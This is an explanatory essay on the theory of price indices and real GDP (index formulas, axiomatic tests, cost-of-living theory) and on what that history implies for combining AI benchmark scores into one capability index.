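# Price indices and GDP as precedents for measuring AI capability with one number

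## Adding up things that share no unit

A price index is a single number for how much prices overall have changed between two periods. Real gross domestic product, or real GDP, is a single number for an economy's output with price changes removed. Governments have compiled both for decades, although the goods and services they cover share no physical unit. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly combine a model's scores on many different tests into one figure for how capable it is, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Economists have had much longer to learn how far such numbers can be trusted, and some of what they learned may apply to AI.

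### Bread, haircuts and software

Suppose a household buys 100 loaves of bread, 10 haircuts and 2 software licences in one year, and 110 loaves, 10 haircuts and 4 licences in the next. It bought more in the second year, but there is no physical answer to how much more. Adding up the items gives 112 and then 124, a rise of 11 percent. If the bread is counted in crates of ten loaves, the totals become 22 and 25, a rise of 14 percent, even though the purchases are the same. If the household had also cut its haircuts from ten to five, the total would rise when bread is counted in loaves and fall when it is counted in crates.

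Weight would not work as a common unit. Services such as haircuts have no weight, and even quantities that share a unit cannot always be meaningfully added. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international rulebook on national accounts, allows quantities to be added only for a single homogeneous product. Ten tonnes of coal and twenty tonnes of sugar are both measured in tonnes, but their sum has no economic meaning. The same is true of ten cars of one type and twenty of another if the two types differ in quality.

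Spending does add up. It is price times quantity, in the same currency for every item, and it comes out the same whether the baker sells by the loaf or by the crate, because a crate costs ten times as much. With some invented prices, the household's two years look like this:

| Item | Year 1 | Year 2 | Price relative | Quantity ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread | 100 × $3.00 = $300 | 110 × $3.30 = $363 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
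| Haircuts | 10 × $30 = $300 | 10 × $36 = $360 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Software licences | 2 × $200 = $400 | 4 × $100 = $400 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,123 | | |

A price relative is an item's price in a given period divided by its price in the starting period, called the reference period. A quantity ratio is the same calculation with quantities instead of prices.

Within year 1, money serves as a common unit, and its rates are not arbitrary. A haircut counts for as much as ten loaves because people could trade one for the other at that rate. According to the United Nations chapter, relative prices in a market system should also reflect both what things cost to make and how useful buyers find them, though actual prices may not always do so.

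Spending rose by 12.3 percent between the two years. This is the nominal change, measured in each year's money, and it combines the extra loaves and licences with dearer haircuts and cheaper software. Measuring the real change, meaning the change in what the household bought, requires valuing both years' purchases at the same prices. At year 1 prices, the second year's purchases would have cost $1,430, a real increase of 43 percent. At year 2 prices, the first year's purchases would have cost $890, which makes the real increase 26 percent. Both figures are correct. They differ because software halved in price, so the two extra licences add much more to the total at the old price than at the new one. The dollar was a common unit within each year, but its value in bread, haircuts and software changed by different amounts between the years. Economists' index formulas differ largely in which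 year's prices or quantities they hold fixed.

### Consumer prices and GDP

A price index is a weighted average of price ratios, and a quantity index is a weighted average of quantity ratios. An item's weight determines how much it influences the result, and in economics it is usually the item's share of spending. Statisticians set the index to a round number, most often 100, in the reference period. Most US consumer price series set the average of 1982 to 1984 to 100, so a value of 110 means prices are 10 percent above that average. The level measures only the change since the reference period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a higher index in one city than in another means prices have risen faster there since the reference period, not that living there costs more. The Bureau also advises readers to compare percentage changes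 rather than index points. A rise from 112.5 to 121.5 and a rise from 225 to 243 are both 8 percent, though the second is twice as many points.

A consumer price index applies this to what households buy. The US version sorts purchases into more than 200 categories, and staff record about 80,000 prices a month from shops, service firms, landlords and doctors' offices. The weights come from surveys of what people spent in earlier years, so the 2023 index used spending from 2021. The index describes an average urban household. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tells readers that someone who spends more than average on medical care while medical prices are rising faster than other prices has a higher personal inflation rate than the published one.

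GDP is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. It counts a loaf of bread but not the flour the bakery bought, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. Mankiw's macroeconomics textbook divides GDP into consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. Nominal GDP can rise because output or prices rose, whereas real GDP rises only with output. To calculate real GDP, statisticians divide nominal GDP by a price index called a deflator. If nominal GDP grows by 13.4 percent while prices rise 5 percent, real GDP has grown by 8 percent, because 1.134 divided by 1.05 is 1.08. Statisticians can then answer what the European Commission presents as the motivating question, how much higher GDP was this year than in previous years.

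### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage a model gets right. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, WinoGrande of short puzzles in common-sense reading, and FrontierMath of very hard mathematics problems. Ten percentage points on WinoGrande and ten on FrontierMath are different achievements, just as a ton of coal and a ton of sugar are different goods. Coal and sugar can be added up by their market prices, but no market sets a rate of exchange between benchmark scores.

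Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which better models may later end. Models can outperform people on a benchmark without saturating it, because they may still differ measurably from each other. Saturation isn't necessarily bad, since on a valid test it means that models have solved the task.

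Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, the amount by which chance alone might move it. They call the result R and define a saturation index as exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 29 of 60 text benchmarks scored high or very high on this index. That count depends on how the error is computed. To stop the largest tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth 88 percent on 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.82, or "high", with the square root and practically zero with the full count. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full counts, the ranking of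 benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The index can also be high when the top models all have similarly low scores. The study is therefore decent evidence on which benchmarks separate models worst, but weaker evidence on how many are used up.

Age seems to be a weak guide to whether a benchmark is saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 54.5 percent of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9 percent of those less than two years old. Akhtar and colleagues themselves call the difference modest and not statistically significant.

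When a test becomes too easy, the usual remedy is to build a harder one, such as MMLU-Pro or Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). That paper instead looks for remaining signs of ability in the transcripts of models that all answer the old questions correctly. A harder test can distinguish the newest models from one another, but replacing the old test removes the shared score needed to compare them with older models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) had this problem. The Indian models it compared had their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other frontier models had no reported scores on either. The paper notes that a missing score does not prove a test is saturated, because a developer may omit one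 to save money or to look better.

Running every model on every test would fill the gaps in the table but wouldn't solve the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, points out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The strong reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande. A shared test helps compare two models only if it is not too hard for both or too easy for both, and such tests are scarce for models released years apart. Ho and colleagues also had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth, even after dropping every model with three results or fewer.

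A price statistician would recognise this situation. It is like a shop where almost nothing sold today was sold ten years ago, and the few older products have prices that no longer change.

### Order, differences and ratios

If someone produces a single number for each model, what we can conclude from it depends on its type of scale. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing any information they record.

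On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. Any relabelling that keeps the order would work just as well.

On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, but the zero point is a convention. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. More generally, replacing every value x with ax + b, where a is positive, loses no information.

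A ratio scale has a true zero, and ratios between its values are meaningful as well as differences. Four kilograms is twice two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds. Multiplying every value by a positive constant is the only transformation that preserves these ratios.

A price index allows ratio statements, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics can recommend percentages over points. A capability scale whose zero is set by convention would need the opposite advice, because "20 percent more capable" would be meaningless on it. Differences in points might mean something, but showing that they do takes evidence. Stevens wrote of his own field that most psychological measurement "aspires to create interval scales, and it sometimes succeeds". He accepted the averaging of ordinal numbers because it often leads to fruitful results, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that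 the steps on the scale are unequal.

### The argument from precedent

A sceptic may object that a single capability number is meaningless because coding, mathematics and common-sense reading have no unit in common. The reply below draws on the economic precedent and is a reconstruction, not any author's own wording. Ho and colleagues, for example, instead defend their single number by citing its simplicity and its agreement with expert assessments and earlier estimates of algorithmic progress.

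1. Price indices and real GDP combine things that have no common physical unit.
2. They are useful for stated purposes.
3. Their usefulness rests on identifiable features: meaningful weights, a rule for linking periods, a rule for changes in quality, and checks from outside.
4. An AI capability index has, or could have, enough of these features.

Therefore the lack of a natural unit does not by itself disqualify an AI capability index.

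The conclusion removes only one objection, and an index that survives it may still be bad. The example of the household buying bread and haircuts is enough to establish premise 1, but the other three premises need testing.

Premise 2 is easy to accept too quickly because price indices and GDP are so widely used. By law, US consumer prices affect the incomes of more than 108 million people, through Social Security, food assistance and other programmes. This shows how much depends on the index, but not that the index is right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics itself says that the best measure of inflation depends on the intended use. GDP is also now used for more than measuring production. In the introductory chapter of the same draft, the United Nations observes that people widely take it as an indicator of a country's general performance, including its people's well-being. So the premise has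 to hold for each purpose separately, and it may hold for some and fail for others.

Premise 3's explanation of why the economic numbers work could be wrong. Price indices and GDP may be useful almost entirely because they rely on market prices. Buyers and sellers settle on a rate between haircuts and loaves before statisticians add them up, but nobody trades points on one benchmark for points on another. If prices are what make the economic numbers useful, a capability index could faithfully copy the linking rules and quality adjustments and still lack market rates for combining benchmarks.

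Premise 4 is vague because it says "could have" and "enough." An index that might one day have outside checks does not have them yet, and anyone who relies on it today needs to know which features it has now. What counts as enough depends on the claim the index is meant to support. Ranking this year's models requires less than showing that one generation improved on the last by twice as much as the generation before did.

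## How a price index weights unlike changes

The argument from precedent relies on price indices having meaningful weights. Those weights come from what people spend, but spending alone doesn't determine the index, because people change what they buy as prices change. For example, in period 0 a loaf of bread and a phone call each cost 1, and a household buys 100 of each. In period 1 a loaf costs 2 and a call costs 0.5, and the household buys 50 loaves and 200 calls.

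| Item | Price, period 0 | Price, period 1 | Price relative | Quantity, period 0 | Quantity, period 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 100 | 50 |
| Phone calls | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 |

The household spends 200 in each period, half on bread and half on calls. One price has doubled and the other has halved, and a price index has to combine these changes into one number.

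### Four formulas

The oldest method is to choose a basket of goods and compare its price at two dates. Diewert (1993), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, traces it to William Fleetwood, an English bishop. In 1707 Fleetwood compared the value of an Oxford student's money with its value in 1460, using 5 quarters of wheat, 4 hogsheads of beer and 6 yards of cloth. In 1780 the Massachusetts legislature used a basket of corn, beef, wool and leather to protect soldiers' pay from wartime inflation. Both assumed that people went on buying the same things. If people's purchases change, someone has to decide which period's basket to price. Étienne Laspeyres proposed using the earlier period's basket in 1871, and Hermann Paasche proposed using the later period's in 1874.

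Write p₀ and p₁ for an item's price in periods 0 and 1, and q₀ and q₁ for the quantities bought. The sign Σ means that the products are added up over all items. Then:

Laspeyres index = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ = (2 × 100 + 0.5 × 100) / (1 × 100 + 1 × 100) = 250 / 200 = 1.25

Paasche index = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ = (2 × 50 + 0.5 × 200) / (1 × 50 + 1 × 200) = 200 / 250 = 0.80

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices (the square root of their product). It is named after Irving Fisher, a Yale economist who campaigned for it in the 1920s, although Arthur Bowley had suggested it in 1899.

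Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(1.25 × 0.80) = 1.00

The Törnqvist index does not price a basket at all. It multiplies the price relatives together, after raising each to a power equal to the item's average share of spending. With s₀ and s₁ for an item's share of spending in the two periods, and Π for multiplication over all items:

Törnqvist index = Π(p₁/p₀)^((s₀ + s₁)/2) = 2^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 = 1.00

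So the same purchases can be used to calculate, without arithmetical error, that prices rose 25 percent, fell 20 percent or stood still. Because total spending did not change, each answer implies a different change in the quantity bought. If prices rose 25 percent, the household got 20 percent less for its money, and if they fell 20 percent, it got 25 percent more. The gap between the answers is usually far smaller, because prices rarely diverge this much from one year to the next.

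### What the weights do

The Laspeyres index is also an average of the price relatives, weighted by each item's share of spending in period 0. Bread and calls each have a weight of one half, so the index is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The Paasche index averages the same price relatives but weights them by the shares of spending the new purchases would have had at the old prices. The 50 loaves and 200 calls would have cost 50 and 200, so the weights are 20 percent for bread and 80 percent for calls, and the index is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80. The Paasche index is lower because the household moved towards calls, which had become cheaper, so the new basket gives their fall in price more weight.

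Economists take weights from spending because relative prices reflect how much buyers value one good against another. In period 0 the household had to give up one call to buy one more loaf, and in period 1 it had to give up four. If it had valued its last loaf in period 1 at less than four calls, it would have been better off buying less bread and more calls. So if it has adjusted its purchases freely, the price ratio reflects what it is willing to give up for one more unit. AI benchmark scores have no obvious counterpart to this rate. The reasoning applies only to the last unit, since the household might give up far more than four calls a loaf to avoid having no bread. It also fails under rationing, when people cannot buy as much as they want at the going price.

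Statisticians must also choose which period's spending to use. Correa Moylan Walsh, an American writer on index numbers, argued in 1901 that both periods must count equally. Adding up what people spent on each good in the two periods would not weight the periods equally. If every price rose tenfold and people bought the same amounts, period 1 would have ten times the influence of period 0. The Törnqvist index avoids this problem by averaging each good's share of spending in the two periods, since shares add up to 100 percent in each period however high prices are.

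If a price index has no explicit weights, the choice of units acts as the weighting. Suppose the index is the average price in period 1 divided by the average price in period 0, and a one-kilogram loaf of bread rises from 1 to 2 while a call falls from 1 to 0.5. If bread is priced by the kilogram, the average rises 25 percent, from 1 to 1.25. If it is priced by the gram, its price goes from 0.001 to 0.002, which hardly affects the average, so the average falls by almost 50 percent. If it is priced by the tonne, the average nearly doubles. Other units can give almost any result between a halving and a doubling.

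William Stanley Jevons's index of the 1860s, the geometric mean of the price relatives, does not have this flaw, because a price relative is the same whether a good is priced by the gram or the kilogram. In the example, the index is √(2 × 0.5), or 1.00. That is reasonable for a household that spends equally on the two goods, but the index would also be 1.00 for a household that spends 90 percent of its budget on bread. Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, therefore considers it unsuitable for combining broad groups of goods when statisticians know how much people spent on each.

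### Properties an index should have

Proponents of the test approach, also called the axiomatic approach, list mathematical properties that a good price index should have and then look for a formula with all of them. Most of these properties, called tests, generalise from the case of a single good, where the price index is just the price ratio and every test is easy to pass.

The *identity* test requires the index to be 1 if no price changes, even if quantities change. Laspeyres proposed it to discredit a formula by Drobisch, who divided total spending in each period by the number of units bought and compared the two averages. Suppose bread had cost 2 and calls 0.5 in both periods, and the household had still moved from 100 of each to 50 loaves and 200 calls. Its average price per item would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.80, so Drobisch's formula would give a 36 percent fall in prices although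 no price had changed.

*Proportionality.* If all the new prices double, the index should double. According to Diewert, most index number theorists regard this as fundamental.

A price index should not change when a good is priced per gram instead of per kilogram. Economists call this property independence of units, or commensurability, and the ratio of average prices lacks it.

The *time reversal* test requires that swapping the two periods turn the index into its reciprocal. If prices doubled going forward, they should halve going backward, and the two results should multiply to 1. The Laspeyres index fails this test. Going backward, it uses the period 1 basket of 50 loaves and 200 calls. That basket cost 200 at period 1 prices and 250 at period 0 prices, so the backward index is 1.25, the same as the forward index. The product of the two is 1.5625, which implies a 56 percent rise even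 though every price has returned to its starting level. The Paasche index errs in the other direction, with 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The Dutch economist N. G. Pierson was so upset that common formulas failed this test that in 1896 he proposed giving up index numbers altogether.

Walsh found that any index formula can be made to pass the time reversal test by dividing the forward index by the backward one and taking the square root. Applied to the Laspeyres index, this gives √(1.25 / 1.25) = 1.00. Correcting the Laspeyres index this way always produces the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, because the backward Laspeyres index is the reciprocal of the forward Paasche index.

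The factor reversal test swaps prices and quantities in a price index's formula to get a quantity index, and requires the two indices to multiply to the change in total spending. In the example, the Laspeyres price and quantity indices are both 1.25 and multiply to 1.5625, although spending did not change. Many researchers have objected to this test. It is reasonable that price change times quantity change should equal spending change, and this can always be ensured by dividing the change in spending by the price index to get the quantity index. It is less clear why both indices must use the same formula.

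Circularity requires that comparing period 2 directly with period 0 give the same result as comparing period 1 with period 0 and period 2 with period 1, then multiplying the two results. If an index met this requirement, statisticians could compare distant years directly or chain together the years between and get the same answer.

The formulas do as follows, where "fixed-weight geometric mean" stands for Jevons's formula with any constant weights that add up to 1:

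| Test | Laspeyres and Paasche | Fisher | Törnqvist | Fixed-weight geometric mean | Ratio of average prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportionality | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Independence of units | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Time reversal | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Factor reversal | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
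| Circularity | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

No formula in the table passes all six tests. The ratio of average prices passes four, one more than the Laspeyres index, but hardly anyone would prefer it for an index that combines bread and phone calls. Counting passes is a poor way to choose a formula because some failures matter much more than others.

### Fisher's contest

Irving Fisher nevertheless thought that tests could identify a single best formula. For *The Making of Index Numbers* (1922), he calculated 134 kinds of index from the prices of 36 commodities between 1913 and 1918. The economist Wesley Mitchell had collected the data for the US War Industries Board. *The Making of Index Numbers in the Early 1920s* (Cruz e Silva and Almeida, 2020) describes how Fisher narrowed them down. He discarded formulas that were biased upward or downward, and those he called freakish because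 they moved erratically, such as medians. That left 47, of which 13 passed both the time reversal and the factor reversal tests. Further criteria reduced these to four, and from the four he chose number 353, the index now named after him, for its accuracy and simple algebra. He estimated its probable error at less than 1 percent.

The British statistician George Udny Yule pointed out in a 1923 review that Fisher's error figure measured only how closely the 13 surviving formulas agreed with each other, so all 13 might be wrong for a given purpose. He seems right. The agreement is good evidence that the choice among the survivors made little difference for those 36 commodities in those years. It can't show that any of them measured what someone needed to know, because Fisher had no independent measurement to compare them with.

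Fisher's index fails the circularity test. He knew that only formulas with constant weights pass it perfectly, but he considered constant weights wrong in principle, since comparing 1913 with 1914 calls for different weights than comparing 1913 with 1915. On his data, the index missed circularity by so little that he thought the discrepancy could be ignored. That finding came from six years of commodity prices and may not hold for goods whose prices and sales change faster.

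Most of the leading specialists rejected the contest to find one best formula. Mitchell wanted to start with the different uses of index numbers and ask which methods suited each. Warren Persons and Allyn Young also doubted that any formula could be best for all purposes, and only Walsh sided with Fisher. Fisher replied that an index formula is a statistical mechanism like the coefficient of correlation, and that varying it with the subject would be absurd. He had thought otherwise in 1902, when he reviewed Walsh's book and criticised him for holding that an index number's purpose has nothing to do with how one measures it.

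### Tests that cannot all be met

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch then showed that there is no perfect formula. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Regarding the Form of an Index Number*, Frisch (1930) worked out what form an index must take to pass certain combinations of tests, and found that no formula can pass three of them together. The first is independence of units. The second, which he called the base test, is closely related to circularity. The third, "determinateness", requires that the index not become zero, infinite or undefined because a single price or quantity falls to zero.

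The proof starts from the base test, which requires that a comparison of two periods through a third not depend on which third period is used. This forces the index to split into two factors, one for each period it compares. Independence of units then means that prices can enter only as ratios or as part of spending. Together, these conditions leave only formulas that multiply the price relatives, each raised to a constant power, by a term that depends on spending. But if one price falls to zero, so does the whole product. One could design the spending term to cancel this out, but then the index would become infinite when a good's quantity fell to zero and its price did not.

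No index can satisfy all of these tests, and Frisch chose to give up independence of units. He felt "a great repugnance" against any index that failed determinateness, because goods constantly enter and leave the market, and their quantities pass through zero when they do. Few have followed him, and Diewert calls independence of units fundamental.

Frisch also found the only formula that passes circularity, factor reversal and independence of units together. It multiplies the ratio of new to old spending by Π((p₁/p₀) / (q₁/q₀))^c, where c is a constant weight for each item, and takes the square root of the result. With equal weights, it gives a sensible 1.00 on the bread-and-calls data, but it fails the identity test because it can show inflation when no price has changed. If both prices had stayed at 1 while the household moved from 100 of each good to 50 loaves and 200 calls, spending would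 have risen from 200 to 250 and the Π term would equal 1. The index would then be √1.25, or about 1.12, which is 12 percent inflation.

An index that keeps identity may instead have to give up weights that change. Diewert sets out a result that only the fixed-weight geometric mean, a formula due to Konüs and Byushgens in 1926, satisfies circularity, identity, proportionality, independence of units and three mild conditions: the index is positive, changes without jumps, and rises when any price in the later period rises. Fixed weights work well as long as people divide their budgets in much the same way each year. If budgets shift while prices diverge, the weights no longer match how people spend.

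Other results favour one formula instead of ruling out all of them. Diewert lists twenty tests, leaving out circularity, and shows that only the Fisher index passes them all. Four of the tests are enough to prove this: positivity, time reversal, quantity reversal and price reversal. Quantity reversal requires the price index to stay the same when the two periods' quantities are swapped. Price reversal requires the implied quantity index to stay the same when the prices are swapped. Price reversal implies that the price index, divided by its value after swapping only the prices, equals the Laspeyres index times the Paasche index. By quantity reversal, the quantities in the divisor can be swapped too, which makes the divisor the backward index. By time reversal, the backward index is 1 over the forward one. The index squared therefore equals Laspeyres times Paasche, and because the index is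 positive, it must be their geometric mean.

The proof is short, but it depends on two contested tests. Swapping quantities while leaving prices in place means imagining that the household bought 50 loaves when bread cost 1 and 100 when it cost 2. People usually buy less when prices rise, and Diewert himself notes that the two tests do not fit an economic theory in which buyers choose quantities based on prices. The choice of tests also partly determined the result, since tests that require equal treatment of the two periods favour an average that treats their baskets equally.

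The Törnqvist index fails nine of the same twenty tests, but it does best when the tests are written in terms of price relatives and spending instead. The poor score matters little in practice, because the Fisher and Törnqvist indices give very similar results when prices and quantities follow smooth trends. The Laspeyres and Paasche indices fail only three of the twenty tests, yet they differ by 45 percentage points on the bread-and-calls data.

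Wolfgang Eichhorn proved in 1978 that, with more than one good, no pair of formulas can give each period a price level and a quantity level, calculated from that period's data alone, that multiply to total spending. If all prices are 1, spending equals the number of items, so the quantity level must be proportional to that number. If all quantities are 1, spending equals the sum of the prices, so the price level must be proportional to that sum. For period 1 of the example, these levels would give total spending of 2.5 × 250 / 2 = 312.5, but the household spent 200. The proof allows any combination of prices and quantities, and economists can avoid this result by assuming that buyers choose quantities in response to prices. Without such an assumption, a price index can compare two periods but cannot give a price level for either one alone.

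### Choosing by purpose

Even without a theory of inflation, the tests can rule out an index that changes merely because bread is priced by the gram, or one that moves when no price has. *The axiomatic approach*, part of a course on price indices, describes a small set of axioms as a first sieve that removes unreasonable formulas, and the remaining tests as a second sieve. The tests in the second sieve can conflict, so people have to choose among them according to what they want the index for. Diewert summarises a similar complaint from Frisch, that once some tests had to be dropped, there was no general agreement on which.

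Economists still haven't reached that agreement after another century of work. The current reference on the theory is the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which six international agencies produced, with Diewert leading the drafting. In a draft of the manual's introduction, the IMF acknowledges that experts do not agree on a single right approach to index numbers. Abe (2025), in *Axiomatic Approach*, stresses choosing a formula for a specific objective, as the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth did in disagreement with Walsh and Fisher.

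Because spending surveys take time, many official consumer price indices use a basket from a year earlier than both of the periods they compare. This kind of index is called a Lowe index, Σp₁q / Σp₀q, where q is the quantity of each item in that earlier basket. As long as the basket stays the same, the index passes both the time reversal and circularity tests, but the basket may no longer resemble what people buy.

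In the bread-and-calls example, the Laspeyres index of 1.25 means the old basket now costs 25% more, and the Paasche index of 0.80 means the new basket costs 20% less than it would have before. The Fisher index of 1.00 doesn't measure the change in cost of either basket. Economists interpret it using a theory of what it costs to live equally well, which requires assumptions about people as well as formulas. Someone who only wants to keep a promise about a fixed basket, as the Massachusetts legislature did, doesn't need the Fisher index. A soldier whose pay of 200 bought 100 loaves and 100 calls would need 250 to buy them again. Although the Fisher index passes all twenty of Diewert's tests, using it to adjust his pay would leave him with 200, which is 50 too little.

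## What justifies a single number

The soldier may not need the full 250 to live as well as before, because calls are now cheap relative to bread and he could buy more calls and less bread. An index that allows for this needs a theory of what buyers want. Some economists have defended price indices without such a theory, by treating every price as a noisy measure of inflation.

### The cost of living equally well

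In 1924 the Russian economist A. A. Konüs defined the true change in the cost of living as a ratio of two minimum costs:

Cost-of-living index = C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀)

Here C(u, p) is the least money that buys a standard of living u at prices p. The standard of living stays fixed, but the basket can change. Economists decide which baskets give the same standard by using a utility function, which assigns a higher number to the basket the household prefers.

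Suppose the household's utility is √(loaves × calls). Its old basket of 100 loaves and 100 calls and its new basket of 50 loaves and 200 calls both have a utility of 100. Each basket costs 200 and is the cheapest way to reach that utility at the prices of its time, so the cost-of-living index is exactly 1.00. If the soldier has these tastes, raising his pay to 250 makes him better off than before, because he could buy 62.5 loaves and 250 calls, which have a utility of 125.

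Nobody observes utility, but purchases put limits on the cost-of-living index. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, sets out Konüs's argument. Enough money to buy the old basket at the new prices is enough for the old standard of living, so the Laspeyres index can't understate the rise in the cost of that standard. Similarly, the Paasche index can't overstate the rise in the cost of the new standard. These limits apply to two different standards of living, but Konüs also proved that for some standard in between, the cost-of-living index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche. This result is strong when the two are half a percentage point apart, because it requires almost no knowledge of tastes, but it is not much help when they are 1.25 and 0.80.

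The index gives the same answer for every standard of living only if preferences are homothetic, meaning that a household with twice the income would buy twice as much of everything at unchanged prices. Diewert concedes that the evidence contradicts this assumption, although he thinks it is probably acceptable within narrow groups of goods. The error can be large when the prices of necessities and luxuries move in opposite directions. Suppose that, whatever the prices, someone would spend 90 percent of their budget on bread when poor and 10 percent when rich, and the rest on calls. If the price of bread doubles and the price of calls halves, the poor standard of living becomes 74 percent more expensive and the rich one 43 percent cheaper.

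Homothetic preferences also make it possible to split a period's spending into a price level and a quantity level, which Eichhorn proved cannot always be done. With the utility function above, the price level is 2√(price of bread × price of a call) and the quantity level is √(loaves × calls). Their product is 200 in both periods, which equals spending.

### Matching tastes that nobody has measured

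To calculate a cost-of-living index directly, statisticians would have to estimate a utility function. In 1976 Diewert showed that under certain assumptions they don't need to. He took the function

f(q) = √(ΣΣ aᵢₖqᵢqₖ)

where the sums run over all pairs of goods and the coefficients aᵢₖ describe how the goods combine. With 200 goods there are 20,100 separate coefficients, far too many to estimate from the usual price data. The Fisher index makes this unnecessary.

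The proof uses the fact that a household that spends its money as well as it can buys each good until the last unit is worth its price. For a homothetic household, this means that each good's price divided by total spending equals its marginal utility (the gain from one more unit) divided by total utility. Diewert substitutes these marginal utilities for the prices in the Fisher quantity index. A term that mixes old and new quantities then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This leaves f(q₁)/f(q₀), the ratio of new to old utility, with the coefficients appearing only within f. Dividing the ratio of new to old spending by this ratio gives the Fisher price index, which therefore equals the cost-of-living index exactly.

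Apart from a change of scale, √(loaves × calls) is the only function in this family that fits both periods' purchases in the bread-and-calls data. This is why the Fisher index equals the 1.00 calculated from that function.

The family is also flexible, because with suitable coefficients it can match the level, slopes and curvature of any smooth homothetic utility function at a chosen point. Diewert called an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible function of this kind. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices are both superlative. For the household that bought bread, haircuts and software, the Laspeyres index is 0.890 and the Paasche index is 0.785, but the Fisher index is 0.836 and the Törnqvist index is 0.839.

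However, being superlative can't be the whole reason for choosing the Fisher index, because the definition requires a good match only near one point. As the economist William Barnett recounts, Diewert illustrated the definition with a family of superlative formulas, one for every value of a number r except zero. Fisher is the case r = 2. As r grows, the formula approaches the geometric mean of the largest and smallest price relatives, whatever people spend on the goods. For bread, haircuts and software, this limit is √(1.20 × 0.50), or 0.77, which is lower than even the Paasche index. Fisher's position between Laspeyres and Paasche is at least as good a reason for choosing it as its being superlative.

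The purchases also don't determine the true index. A household with homothetic preferences could have bought the same two baskets with a true index anywhere from 0.80 to 1.25 if its willingness to swap calls for bread jumped at certain proportions. Treating Fisher's 1.00 as exact therefore depends on the utility function Diewert assumed.

He also assumed a single buyer, whereas official indices cover millions. Suppose the bread-and-calls data came from two people, one who always spends 100 on bread and one who always spends 100 on calls. Together they would buy 100 loaves and 100 calls in period 0, and 50 loaves and 200 calls in period 1, as in the example. The Fisher index would still be 1.00, even though neither person substituted calls for bread and the cost of living doubled for the bread buyer and halved for the caller.

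Tastes must also be stable. If the household buys more calls because it has come to like them more, there may be no common standard of living whose cost a statistician could compare. Storage causes problems over short periods, because people stock up on tinned food during a sale and eat it later. Diewert thinks daily cost-of-living indices for individual households may be more or less meaningless.

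His general defence is that people do buy more of what becomes cheaper, and that the theory only formalises this. That seems right, and it gives a good reason to expect the Laspeyres index to overstate the cost of maintaining a standard of living, but a weaker reason to believe any particular estimate of how much.

### One inflation rate, measured with error

Jevons instead saw an index as a way to estimate the change in the value of gold. When money was gold, a fall in its value should have raised all prices in the same proportion, while bad harvests and new machines pushed individual prices above or below the common change. In an average, he wrote, "the independent fluctuations will more or less destroy each other". Edgeworth developed the idea, which economists now call the stochastic approach.

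Diewert (2021), in *Stochastic Approaches to Index Number Theory*, writes it as a simple model. For each item n,

pₙ₁ / pₙ₀ = a + eₙ

where a is the common inflation rate, written as a ratio, and eₙ is a random error that averages zero. The least-squares estimate of a is the plain average of the price relatives, a formula that Gian Rinaldo Carli used in 1764. If the errors instead apply to the logarithms of the price relatives, the estimate is Jevons's geometric mean. For bread and calls, Carli's formula gives 1.25 and Jevons's gives 1.00. Carli's formula fails the time reversal test, and it always errs upward unless all prices change in proportion.

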